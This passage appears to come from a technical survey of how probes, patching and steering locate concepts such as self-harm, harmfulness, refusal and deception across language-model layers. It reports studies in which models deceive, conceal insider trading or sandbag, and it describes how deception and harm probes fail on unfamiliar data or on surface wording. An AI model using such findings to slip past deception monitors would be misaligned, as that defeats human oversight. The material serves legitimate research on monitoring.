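| SH-Detection | Gemma-3-4B | 34 of 34 | 0.969 | 2.64 | 1.18 |

Probes always did best at the last or second-to-last layer. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report this as 93% to 97% of depth, which matches the table if one counts layers from zero. In Llama 3.2-3B on SH-Detection, however, Cohen's d peaked at 2.20 at layer 14 and had fallen to 2.08 by layer 27, where the probe did best.

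Both results can be true because the probe doesn't have to score posts along the mean difference. At layer 27, it did better than the mean difference by 0.62 standard deviations (2.70 against 2.08). At layer 14, its advantage must have been smaller than 0.50, since its AUROC was below 0.972 and d was 2.20. The later layers contained more information that a probe could use, even though the averages were slightly less separated relative to the noise along the line between them.

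Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that directions in the middle of the network may be potent but not yet sufficient for accurate classification. That claim seems too strong, because a d of 2.20 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.94 if the scores are Gaussian. Scoring posts along the mean difference at layer 14 would already classify them fairly well.

The peak at layer 14 is also shallow. The drop in d from 2.20 to 2.08 corresponds to a drop in AUROC from 0.940 to 0.929, and with 300 posts per class each value of d has a standard error of about 0.10. The study doesn't mention held-out posts for d, and computing a direction and its score on the same posts inflates the score. For example, if activations vary equally in 25 dimensions and a researcher assigns 200 posts to each class at random, the two averages will differ slightly in every dimension by chance, and d will be about 0.5. This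 inflation may be why d exceeds the probe's distance in three rows of the table. It grows with the number of dimensions in which activations vary, so it could differ between layers and move the peak.

In Gemma-3-4B, d and AUROC diverge much more. On SH-Detection, its probe nearly matched Llama 3.2-3B's, but its d was only 1.18, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros interpret this as a self-harm signal spread over many directions. But a linear probe also scores posts along a single direction, so the signal may lie along one direction other than the mean difference. In the earlier toy example of six requests, the gap was more than twice as wide along the Fisher direction as along the mean difference. A few high-variance entries could have the same effect in Gemma.

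Raw distance would have given another ranking. Before division by the standard deviation, the gap between class averages was 6,767 in Gemma on SH-Detection and 3.1 in Llama 3.2-1B on X-Sensitive, but Gemma's d is slightly lower (1.18 against 1.26).

### Why the best probe layer is often uncertain

Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes were about equally accurate at ten neighbouring layers, and such ties can span many more layers. *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal*, a blog post about the 32-layer model Qwen 3.5-4B, reports that a probe for instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.902 at layer 1, 0.996 at layer 2 and 1.000 at every layer from 11 to 31.

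Near-perfect scores may also make the peak layer vary widely between models. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 and reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 with each. According to a Papernotes summary, the best layers were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62, or between 31% and 97% of depth. The models may really differ that much, but with scores this high, a few examples could determine which layer scores highest.

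Regularisation can also change the layer at which probe accuracy peaks. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on the sum of squared weights. If every activation at a layer is ten times as large, weights a tenth as large give the same scores, and the penalty falls to a hundredth. A fixed penalty setting is therefore weaker at layers with larger activations, which are usually later in the network. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros used one setting throughout and did not rescale the activations. This may partly explain their late peaks, although a weaker penalty can also reduce accuracy by letting the probe overfit. Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by tying the penalty to each layer's average variance.

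The order in which researchers tune a probe also matters. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They first compared every fifth layer with a penalty of 1. They kept the top five layers, compared types of probe and ways of combining tokens, and only then tried six penalties from 0.000001 to 10,000. They chose layer 33 and a penalty of 0.0001, but any layer that did poorly at a penalty of 1 would already have been dropped. The penalty also affected their finding about two Qwen models, where chat training appeared to separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods only when the penalty was 1.

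The number of examples has a similar effect. With few examples, a probe can't reliably estimate which directions to discount, so its accuracy depends partly on how easy those directions are to estimate at each layer. The layer with the highest accuracy with 400 posts may not have the highest with 4,000. On X-Sensitive, the standard deviation of AUROC across the five folds was 0.040 or more in three of the four models, so small differences between neighbouring layers are hard to interpret.

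### Which tokens the probe reads

Token position can affect probe accuracy far more than a difference of a few layers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B in scenarios that gave it an incentive to deceive without telling it to. At layer 35, a probe on the tokens of the model's response reached an AUROC of 0.981, while a probe on the last token of the prompt reached only 0.604. The model has written nothing by the end of the prompt, and whether it will deceive may not yet be determined. Someone who measured only there could wrongly conclude that the layer contains almost no information about deception.

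Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, seem to show the opposite. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B with different settings and calculated how much each setting contributed to the variation in AUROC on new scenarios:

| Setting | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions used in training | 70.6% |
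| Layer | 2.7% |
| Facts used in training | 2.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each setting. They tried dozens of instruction pairs but only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42. Most of their token choices were different stretches of the response, and none was the last token of the prompt. Still, their result shows that the wording of a contrast set can matter much more than moving 11 layers within the second half of a network.

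The choice of tokens could also change how scores vary across layers. The last token contains information about earlier words only after attention has moved it there, whereas an average over all tokens includes those words from the start. Averaging should therefore raise scores in early layers more than in late ones. The self-harm probes used only the last token, which may be part of why their scores peaked in late layers.

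### Probes that read the wording instead of the harm

Even a clear and stable peak may reflect something other than the intended concept. On X-Sensitive, most of the posts that the self-harm probes wrongly flagged were mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings, or descriptions of other people's crises. These posts share vocabulary with self-harm posts but don't express the writer's own distress.

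Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied this problem systematically for malicious requests. They trained probes on the last token's final-layer activations in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They then compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words and short phrases. These classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A probe could therefore have achieved most of its accuracy on these datasets without any information about harm beyond the wording.

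To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts to remove their typical structure, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also misclassified as malicious 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

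They repeated part of the work at three depths. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets, and the second is accuracy on AdvBench, which contains only harmful prompts and was not used in training.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2%, 24.0% | 99.7%, 38.4% | 99.6%, 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9%, 23.3% | 99.6%, 31.7% | 99.5%, 41.7% |
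| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1%, 32.5% | 99.9%, 46.0% | 99.6%, 43.4% |

An accuracy of 94% or more after a single layer suggests that the datasets differ in ways that take little processing to detect. The most accurate layer in Llama also depends on the prompts. The middle layer leads by 0.1 percentage points on familiar prompts, and the last layer leads by 10 on AdvBench.

However, the AdvBench figures overstate how badly the probes fail. Every AdvBench prompt is harmful, so accuracy depends on the probe's threshold as well as its direction. If all scores dropped by the same amount on the new prompts, a probe could miss nearly every harmful prompt and still rank them all above harmless ones from similar sources. AUROC on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts would have distinguished a poor threshold from a poor direction.

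The study also doesn't show that the activations lack information about harm. The training data contained no harmless prompts with the structure of malicious ones, so the probes could fit it without separating structure from content. Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harmfulness, because the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of ordinary prompts correctly when asked directly. But that test used the original datasets, on which classifiers that use only word counts also do well. Asking the models about the altered prompts would have provided better evidence.

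A probe's accuracy across layers may therefore reflect a surface cue rather than the concept being located. If the harmful prompts in a contrast set all begin with "How to", accuracy may peak at the layer where the model best represents that phrasing.

### Control tasks and the amount of data a probe needs

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe is merely memorising its training data. They gave every distinct word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

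Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which layer looks best. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second, but substantially less selective. Part of the first-layer probes' accuracy may have come from recognising individual words.

Voita and Titov proposed another check in 2020, which takes into account how much data a probe needs. Suppose a probe sees examples one at a time and must predict each label yᵢ from the activation hᵢ before learning the answer. The total cost in bits is:

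cost = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ, all earlier examples)

Encoding a label takes one bit when the probe is guessing between two options, and almost none when it confidently predicts the right one. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and at each of two layers the probe guesses until it learns to give the right label a probability of 0.95, after which each label takes 0.074 bits. The total is about 167 bits if the probe guesses for the first 100 examples at one layer, and about 537 if it guesses for the first 500 at the other. Final accuracy would be the same at both layers, but the label is much easier to extract at the first. In practice, researchers retrain the probe after each block of examples instead of after every one.

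Neither method detects a misleading cue in the data. Random labels test for memorisation, but a probe that relies on "How to" has learned a rule that works on new prompts from the same source. It would score well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would look selective. A control task is also less informative when each label belongs to a whole text that appears only once, because memorised labels don't help with new texts. A probe needs few examples to learn an obvious surface cue, which reduces the number of bits, so a flawed contrast set could make a layer look better.

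More data from the same source doesn't solve this either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained lie-detection probes on varying amounts of data and tested them on kinds of lie they had not seen. With the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. Performance on unfamiliar lies held steady up to about 560 examples and then declined, while performance on familiar lies kept improving. The additional examples apparently helped the probes exploit features specific to the training data. A better control is to test the probe on texts in which the suspected cue and the concept no longer occur together, such as the altered malicious prompts.

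### Deception probes on unfamiliar kinds of deception

Deception is the safety-relevant concept with the most evidence on this point. In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B by having the model process simple facts under honest and dishonest instructions. *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* reports that the probe's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.999 on four test sets, including one where the model concealed insider trading. These results were impressive because the test scenarios were very different from the training data.

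The same method has worked less reliably in smaller models. Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-9B and measured an AUROC of 0.984 in a game that required convincing lies, but 0.374 on questions from the MASK benchmark, which pressure a model to contradict facts it has learned. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the probe's AUROC was 0.779 on role-play and 0.458 on insider trading.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to give honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones. By the earlier formula for Gaussian classes, this happens when w·Δ_new is negative, where w is the probe's weight vector and Δ_new is the mean difference for the new kind of deception. The new kind may still be easy to detect along another direction. Reversing the probe's sign would fix the ranking, but one needs labelled examples of the new kind to know that the sign is wrong.

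Sometimes the labels explain the reversal. Ying and colleagues built one dataset in which the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against the request and is labelled a lie. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. It had presumably learned, in part, to associate truth with the label "lie", so the score is weak evidence about whether the model confuses truth with falsehood.

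In other cases the probe learned too narrow a direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested a deception probe on two insider-trading datasets and one on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained directly on each test dataset, using only 100 principal components, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained information the original probe missed. Natarajan and colleagues likewise reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets when they trained on examples from the same dataset.

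Transfer can also be better in one direction than the other. Luikham found that a probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception. This may be because a probe can succeed on instructed examples by detecting the instruction, which spontaneous examples lack.

More varied training data helps considerably. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying, and it performed well on every kind. Kumar found that changes in writing style caused near-perfect probes to fail, but probes trained on some styles reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen.

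### A cosine that predicts transfer

The choice of distance measure matters for comparing probes as well as layers. Ying and colleagues asked whether the angle between two probes' weights predicts how well one works on the other's data. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. A version that takes the data's spread into account explained 98%:

cos_S(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·S w_B) / √( (w_A·S w_A)(w_B·S w_B) )

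The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the test examples. It uses S, the total covariance of the test data, where Mahalanobis distance would use the inverse, because it compares weights rather than displacements.

Ying and colleagues leave the reason for the close fit to future work, but much of it follows from the definitions. Suppose probe B is the Fisher discriminant for the test data, so that w_B is proportional to S⁻¹Δ. Then S w_B is proportional to Δ, and the formula becomes:

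cos_S(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Δ / √( (w_A·S w_A)(Δ·S⁻¹Δ) )

The numerator is the gap between the two classes in probe A's scores, and the first factor under the root is the variance of those scores. The second factor is the same for every probe tested on that dataset. The cosine is therefore probe A's separation of the classes divided by the best possible separation, and for Gaussian classes it determines the AUROC. This helps explain why transfer succeeds or fails. Using the cosine to predict transfer to a new kind of deception requires labelled examples of that deception, because probe B has to be trained on them.

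Ordinary cosine does worse because the activations varied in fewer than about 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions and still give nearly the same scores. So a low cosine between probes from two layers or two datasets is poor evidence that they detect different things.

### Whether the best layer changes with the dataset

Kumar attributes poor transfer to geometry, meaning that different kinds of deception lie along different directions, and rejects the explanation that the chosen layer suits one kind and not another. According to Papernotes, Kumar tested this by retraining probes on their original dataset at the layer that worked best for the other dataset. This lowered AUROC by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and by 0.028 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained.

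That is good evidence against the simplest version of the layer explanation. But the two datasets may share a direction at a different layer from the one where a probe trained on the second dataset does best. Ruling out every layer would require measuring transfer at each one. Results from Anthropic also support Kumar's conclusion. Its researchers fine-tuned entire models to judge whether the models had lied. These detectors, which were not limited to one layer or a linear rule, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

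How far the peak itself moves between datasets varies by study. In the self-harm study it moved by at most one layer, though both datasets contained social media posts about the same subject. *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* found a larger difference in Qwen 3.5-4B between stating falsehoods and concealing insider trading. The probe's score for falsehoods rose to 1.000 at layer 11 and stayed there. The score for concealment stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 from layer 0 to layer 19, then fell to between 0.72 and 0.74 at layers 20 to 23. The blog post presents this as evidence of two separate mechanisms. However, the two datasets also differ greatly in length and format, and the score of about 0.8 at layer 0 suggests that the probe for concealment partly relied on surface cues.

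An existing probe may be most accurate on new data at still other layers. Apollo's researchers chose layer 22 of 80 using role-play data, and the choice of layer made little difference on most test sets. On one insider-trading set, performance dropped sharply after layer 29. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography and tested it on lies about science in Qwen2.5-1.5B. AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, highest at intermediate depths and lowest at the last layer. However, both sets used the same template, which the probe may have been detecting.

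Ying and colleagues measured transfer between factual truth and sycophantic lying at many layers in several models. Transfer usually peaked twice, once in the middle layers and once near the end. The best layer for factual truth was the same before and after chat training in every model family they tested, but the base models lost more accuracy in the later layers. A late layer chosen in a chat model could therefore work much less well in the base model, even though both models have the same peak layer.

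## How interventions measure where a concept matters

To test whether a model relies on a concept, researchers also alter the model's activations and measure how the output changes. A probe can't show this reliance, even if it transfers perfectly to new data. Repeating the test at every layer gives another layer profile, which peaks where the alteration has the largest effect. The peak depends on what researchers alter, how strongly they alter it and how they score the output.

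### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. The first uses a clean prompt that produces the behaviour, and the researcher stores its activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt that doesn't produce it. The third uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the stored clean one and lets the later layers continue from there. The *normalised indirect effect* is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

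effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Here m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model names the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the landmark's name lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A patch that raised the probability to 0.5 would have an effect of 0.54.

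If a researcher copied every activation at a layer from the clean run, across all token positions, the later layers would receive only clean activations and reproduce the clean answer. The effect would be 1 at every layer. A patching profile has a peak only because researchers patch part of a layer, such as one token position, one module's output or one direction. The peak therefore depends on the part they chose as well as on the concept.

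Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to produce the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the original activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that these two tests are not symmetric. If two token positions hold the same information and the model can answer from either, restoring one fully restores the answer, while corrupting one has no effect. If the answer requires both positions, restoring one has no effect, while corrupting one destroys the answer.

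Ablation also tests need, while steering tests whether an added direction can change the behaviour.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, clean into corrupted | Restores an activation | The activation suffices, given the rest of the corrupted run |
| Patching, corrupted into clean | Replaces an activation | The behaviour needs the activation |
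| Ablation | Removes a component or direction | The behaviour needs what was there |
| Steering | Adds a direction | The direction can change the behaviour |

### The same activations with different effects

Layers A, B and C, the invented layers on which the distance measures disagreed, had no later computation attached. Suppose that each now affects the output through a linear readout r, a vector that summarises how later layers respond to small changes. Adding a vector v to the activation then changes the output score by r·v. These are the effects of adding the mean difference:

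| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C | Layer C, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (10, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Readout | (0.3, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 2) |
| Effect on the output | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

With the first three readouts, the largest effect is at layer A, where a probe does worst. Layer C has no effect because its readout ignores y, even though a probe separates the classes there almost perfectly. Changing that readout to (0.5, 2) makes layer C the most influential of the three. The activations don't change, so every distance, AUROC and CKA score stays the same. Measures computed from activations alone therefore can't determine which layer matters most to the output. In a real network, training shapes the activations and the later weights together, so the two may well be related, but only an intervention can show how closely.

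Layer C also shows why successful steering isn't evidence that the model needs a direction. With the layer's original readout, adding (6, 0) raises the output by 3, as much as adding the mean difference does at layer A. But harmful and harmless requests have the same average x at layer C, so x can't be what distinguishes them. Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, and there are many directions along which a strong enough push will change behaviour. To show that the model ordinarily uses the direction, a researcher has to remove the variation along it and see whether the behaviour changes.

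The measured effect also depends on how one removes the concept. At layer A, setting x to its overall average of 105 removes the difference between the classes and moves each class's average output by 1.5. Setting x to zero lowers the output by about 31.5, about ten times the difference between the classes' average outputs. Most of that drop comes from losing a large component that both classes share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends patching over ablation in most situations.

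### Where information flows and where an edit works

The results of causal measures can conflict with each other as much as those of distance measures do. In an early example from 2022, Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of patching that adds noise to the subject's name and then restores activations one place at a time. Restoring activations had the largest effect on average in fairly early layers, so they chose those layers for ROME, which changes a fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP.

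Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing indicates where to edit. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, completed correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of a chosen false answer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

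Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and other editing methods. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model answer correctly given the same noisy prompt that tracing used.

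Their explanation is that tracing measures where information about the fact flows during an ordinary run, while an edit succeeds wherever a change can override that information. Because layers add to a shared residual stream, one layer can override what several others contribute. A good layer for editing a concept therefore may not be one where the model stores it.

### Effects that later layers undo

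An intervention can change the activations as intended without changing the output. In *Stories in Space*, this happened when the researchers steered one layer with a probe's weights. They attribute it to *self-repair*, in which later layers compensate for a change. Steering one layer with the mean difference did work, so a failed test at layer 9 would have depended on the direction as much as on the layer.

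A push can also fade through dilution, without any repair. Each later layer adds its own output, and as activations get longer, a push of fixed length makes up a smaller share of the total. To help tell repair from dilution, researchers can check whether the later modules' outputs shift in the direction opposite to the push, since dilution doesn't require such a shift.

The effect can also depend on how long the steering lasts. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied refusal in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They added a harmfulness direction at layer 10 during a single pass, then estimated at each layer how strongly the activation favoured a refusal token. To do this they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation. The table gives the change in the token's log-probability:

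| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from steering | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

An increase of 1.70 in log-probability makes the token about 5.5 times as likely. Kompella and Mahajan describe the effect as decaying within about two layers, but by their figures nearly all of it remained at layer 12, and it was gone by the output. However, the refusal token may have been a poor place to look for an effect. Without steering, its log-probability at the output was −38.4, so the model had practically no chance of choosing it there. A reasoning model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a change in its eventual decision may not show up in one early token.

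When the push was repeated at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted and 4% of the harmless ones. In a separate test comparing layers, the share of harmful requests refused was 87% at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14.

Gradient attribution, another causal measure, placed refusal in a different layer. It multiplies a module's output by the rate at which the refusal score changes with that output, which approximates the effect of removing the module. Nearly all of the net effect came from layer 18, the last layer. Both results can be right, and "the refusal layer" could refer to either layer, because a change at layer 8 can start a process that ends with layer 18 producing the refusal.

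### Whole activations and single directions

Researchers can patch an entire activation or only its component along one direction, and the two can favour different places. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, compared them on multiple-choice questions. They first trained a probe to predict from the activation at the line break after each option whether the model would choose that option. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, patching along it gives:

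h_patched = h_corrupted + (w·h_clean − w·h_corrupted) w

This copies the clean value along w and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The corrupted prompts swapped either the letters or the texts of two options. The clean activation could therefore go to the option with the same text or to the option with the same letter. These are the normalised effects:

| Model | Swapped | Whole activation, same text | Whole activation, same letter | One direction, same text | One direction, same letter |
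|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letters | 1.02 | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Texts | 0.70 | 0.18 | −0.28 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | Texts | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Patching one direction always worked better with the same letter, while patching the whole activation worked better with the same text in three of the four rows. In Llama with swapped texts, the two methods gave opposite results by a wide margin. A whole activation contains the option's wording and much else, so a large effect doesn't show which part caused it, and a small effect may only mean that the rest of the activation was incompatible with its new context. Patching a single direction is more specific but can miss information that spans several directions. Wong and colleagues recommend comparing interventions that change the same number of dimensions.

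### How hard to push

Steering profiles are hard to interpret if the push is effectively stronger at some layers than at others. The three example layers show how much this matters, using their original readouts:

| Push along the mean difference | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mean difference | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Length 1 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 10% of the class averages' length | 3.15 | 0.07 | 0 |

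Pushes of equal length move the peak from A to B, and pushes set to an equal share of the activation's length move it back, so no scaling is neutral. Setting the push as a share of the usual activation length makes sense for models that rescale activations before each module, because it changes the direction of the module's input by a similar amount at every layer. Kompella and Mahajan report their push this way for layer 10, where it was about 27% of the usual length, but they kept the same strength when they compared layers. If activations in their model get longer with depth, as they usually do, the push was relatively weaker at layer 14 than at layer 5, which may explain part of the decline.

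A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers also need to compare the chosen direction with others of the same length. In Sarvam-30B, the harmfulness direction turned 65% of the accepted harmful requests into refusals, while a random direction turned about 13%, which is good evidence that the harmfulness direction matters. But a random direction is a weak control, because in thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost everything later layers respond to. A direction computed from the same activations with shuffled labels would be a stronger one.

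Researchers can also measure how much an intervention damages the model's predictions on unrelated text. Kompella and Mahajan used perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One intervention in the last layer made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had accepted and raised perplexity by 9%. Another produced no refusals and raised perplexity almost 24-fold. They didn't measure perplexity for steering at layer 10, so we can't tell from their figures whether steering there changed behaviour with less damage. A fair comparison would adjust the strength of the intervention at each layer until perplexity rose by the same small amount, say 5%, and then compare the changes in behaviour. Even then, the interventions might differ in how much they damaged reasoning or translation.

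### Activations the model would never produce

A patch or push can create an activation unlike any that the model produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this must happen in a simple case. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues also found such activations in practice when they used mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that patching it produces the expected answer.

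The drift is harmless for most purposes if it doesn't affect later layers. But if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, the model may still give the expected answer, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model normally computes the answer that way.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway contains units of the form:

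output = max(0, u·h − b)

Here h is the input to a later MLP, u is a direction, and b is slightly larger than the largest value of u·h on the test prompts. The unit therefore stays at zero until an intervention pushes h unusually far along u. Liu and Chen ran 1.4 million interventions. After each successful one, they switched off the planted pathways to see whether the answer changed.

The distance between a patched activation and normal ones was a poor warning sign of misleading successes. In a task that required choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest normal activation identified them with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which means they tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with an AUROC of 0.82 for one kind of planted pathway in GPT-2 and 0.32 for another task in Qwen2.5-7B.

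These results count against the remedy in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers. The library flags patched activations whose Mahalanobis distance from normal ones exceeds 2. That cut-off is also far too low if the distance uses the full covariance. For Gaussian activations with 4,096 entries, a normal example has a distance of about 64, so the library would flag almost everything. It then classes a flagged activation as misleading if the patch closes at least a tenth of the original gap, but a genuinely successful patch would do that too.

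Liu and Chen had more success with a test of what happens after the patch. They rerun the model while keeping every later MLP unit within the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, the preference depended on unusual activity. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. In the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination of unit activities was unusual.

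By this test, the problem is rare in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on out-of-range activity, though the test would miss unusual combinations of activity. Trained interventions such as DAS need more caution. In the pronoun task, at least 81% of DAS successes came mainly through planted pathways when those pathways pushed units out of range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of DAS successes on a grammar task depended on out-of-range activity when DAS searched at the last token and could not use the directions that normally carry the answer. A researcher who optimises a direction separately at each layer may therefore find one that changes the model's output at layers where the model doesn't ordinarily use the concept.

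### How to score the output

Changing the output measure can change where in the network an intervention appears to have the most effect, even when the intervention stays the same. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including a measure that is roughly linear in logits (the raw token scores behind the probabilities), such as the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits. Measuring probability exaggerates effects near the point where the answer flips and hides effects elsewhere.

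Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and the logit difference is 4 on clean prompts and −4 on corrupted ones. Patching layer 5 raises the corrupted logit difference by 3 on every prompt. Patching layer 9 raises it by 5 on half the prompts and has no effect on the others.

| Output measure | Average effect at layer 5 | Average effect at layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.38 | 0.31 |
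| Probability of the right answer | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Layer 5 wins by one measure and layer 9 by the other, because only the patch at layer 9 flips any answers.

The choice of output measure also affects how much each token position appears to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts, and used a ratio to compare how strongly each measure emphasised the last token of the subject's name. When the prompts were corrupted with noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. With replacement tokens, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. In both cases, probability made the effect look more concentrated on that token.

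### Which token and which sentence

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* placed harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt. It also checked neighbouring positions and found that requests grouped by harmfulness only at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did.

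Even with interventions, what the refusal direction seems to represent depends on how researchers score the output. In a discussion of the work, a reader pointed out that "refusal" meant phrases such as "Sorry" in one experiment and the answer "No" to a question about harm in another, although a model that answers "No" has not declined to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may mainly promote words that express refusal rather than represent a decision to decline.

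For models that reason in writing, the relevant position may be a sentence they generate long after the prompt. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the sentence at which a model commits to deceiving. They used five scenarios that reward deception without asking for it, such as selling a car with hidden defects or bluffing at cards. They kept the first k sentences of the model's reasoning, generated 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in deception:

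rate(k) = deceptive continuations after sentence k / 50

A sentence is a point of commitment if it raises this rate by more than 0.3. With 50 continuations, that is about three standard errors of the difference, so chance would rarely produce an increase that large. The method intervenes on the text instead of the activations, so it identifies the sentence where commitment occurs but not the layer.

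On average, the first such sentence came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. However, many deceptive traces had none:

| Model | Deceptive traces with a commitment point | Honest traces with a commitment point |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

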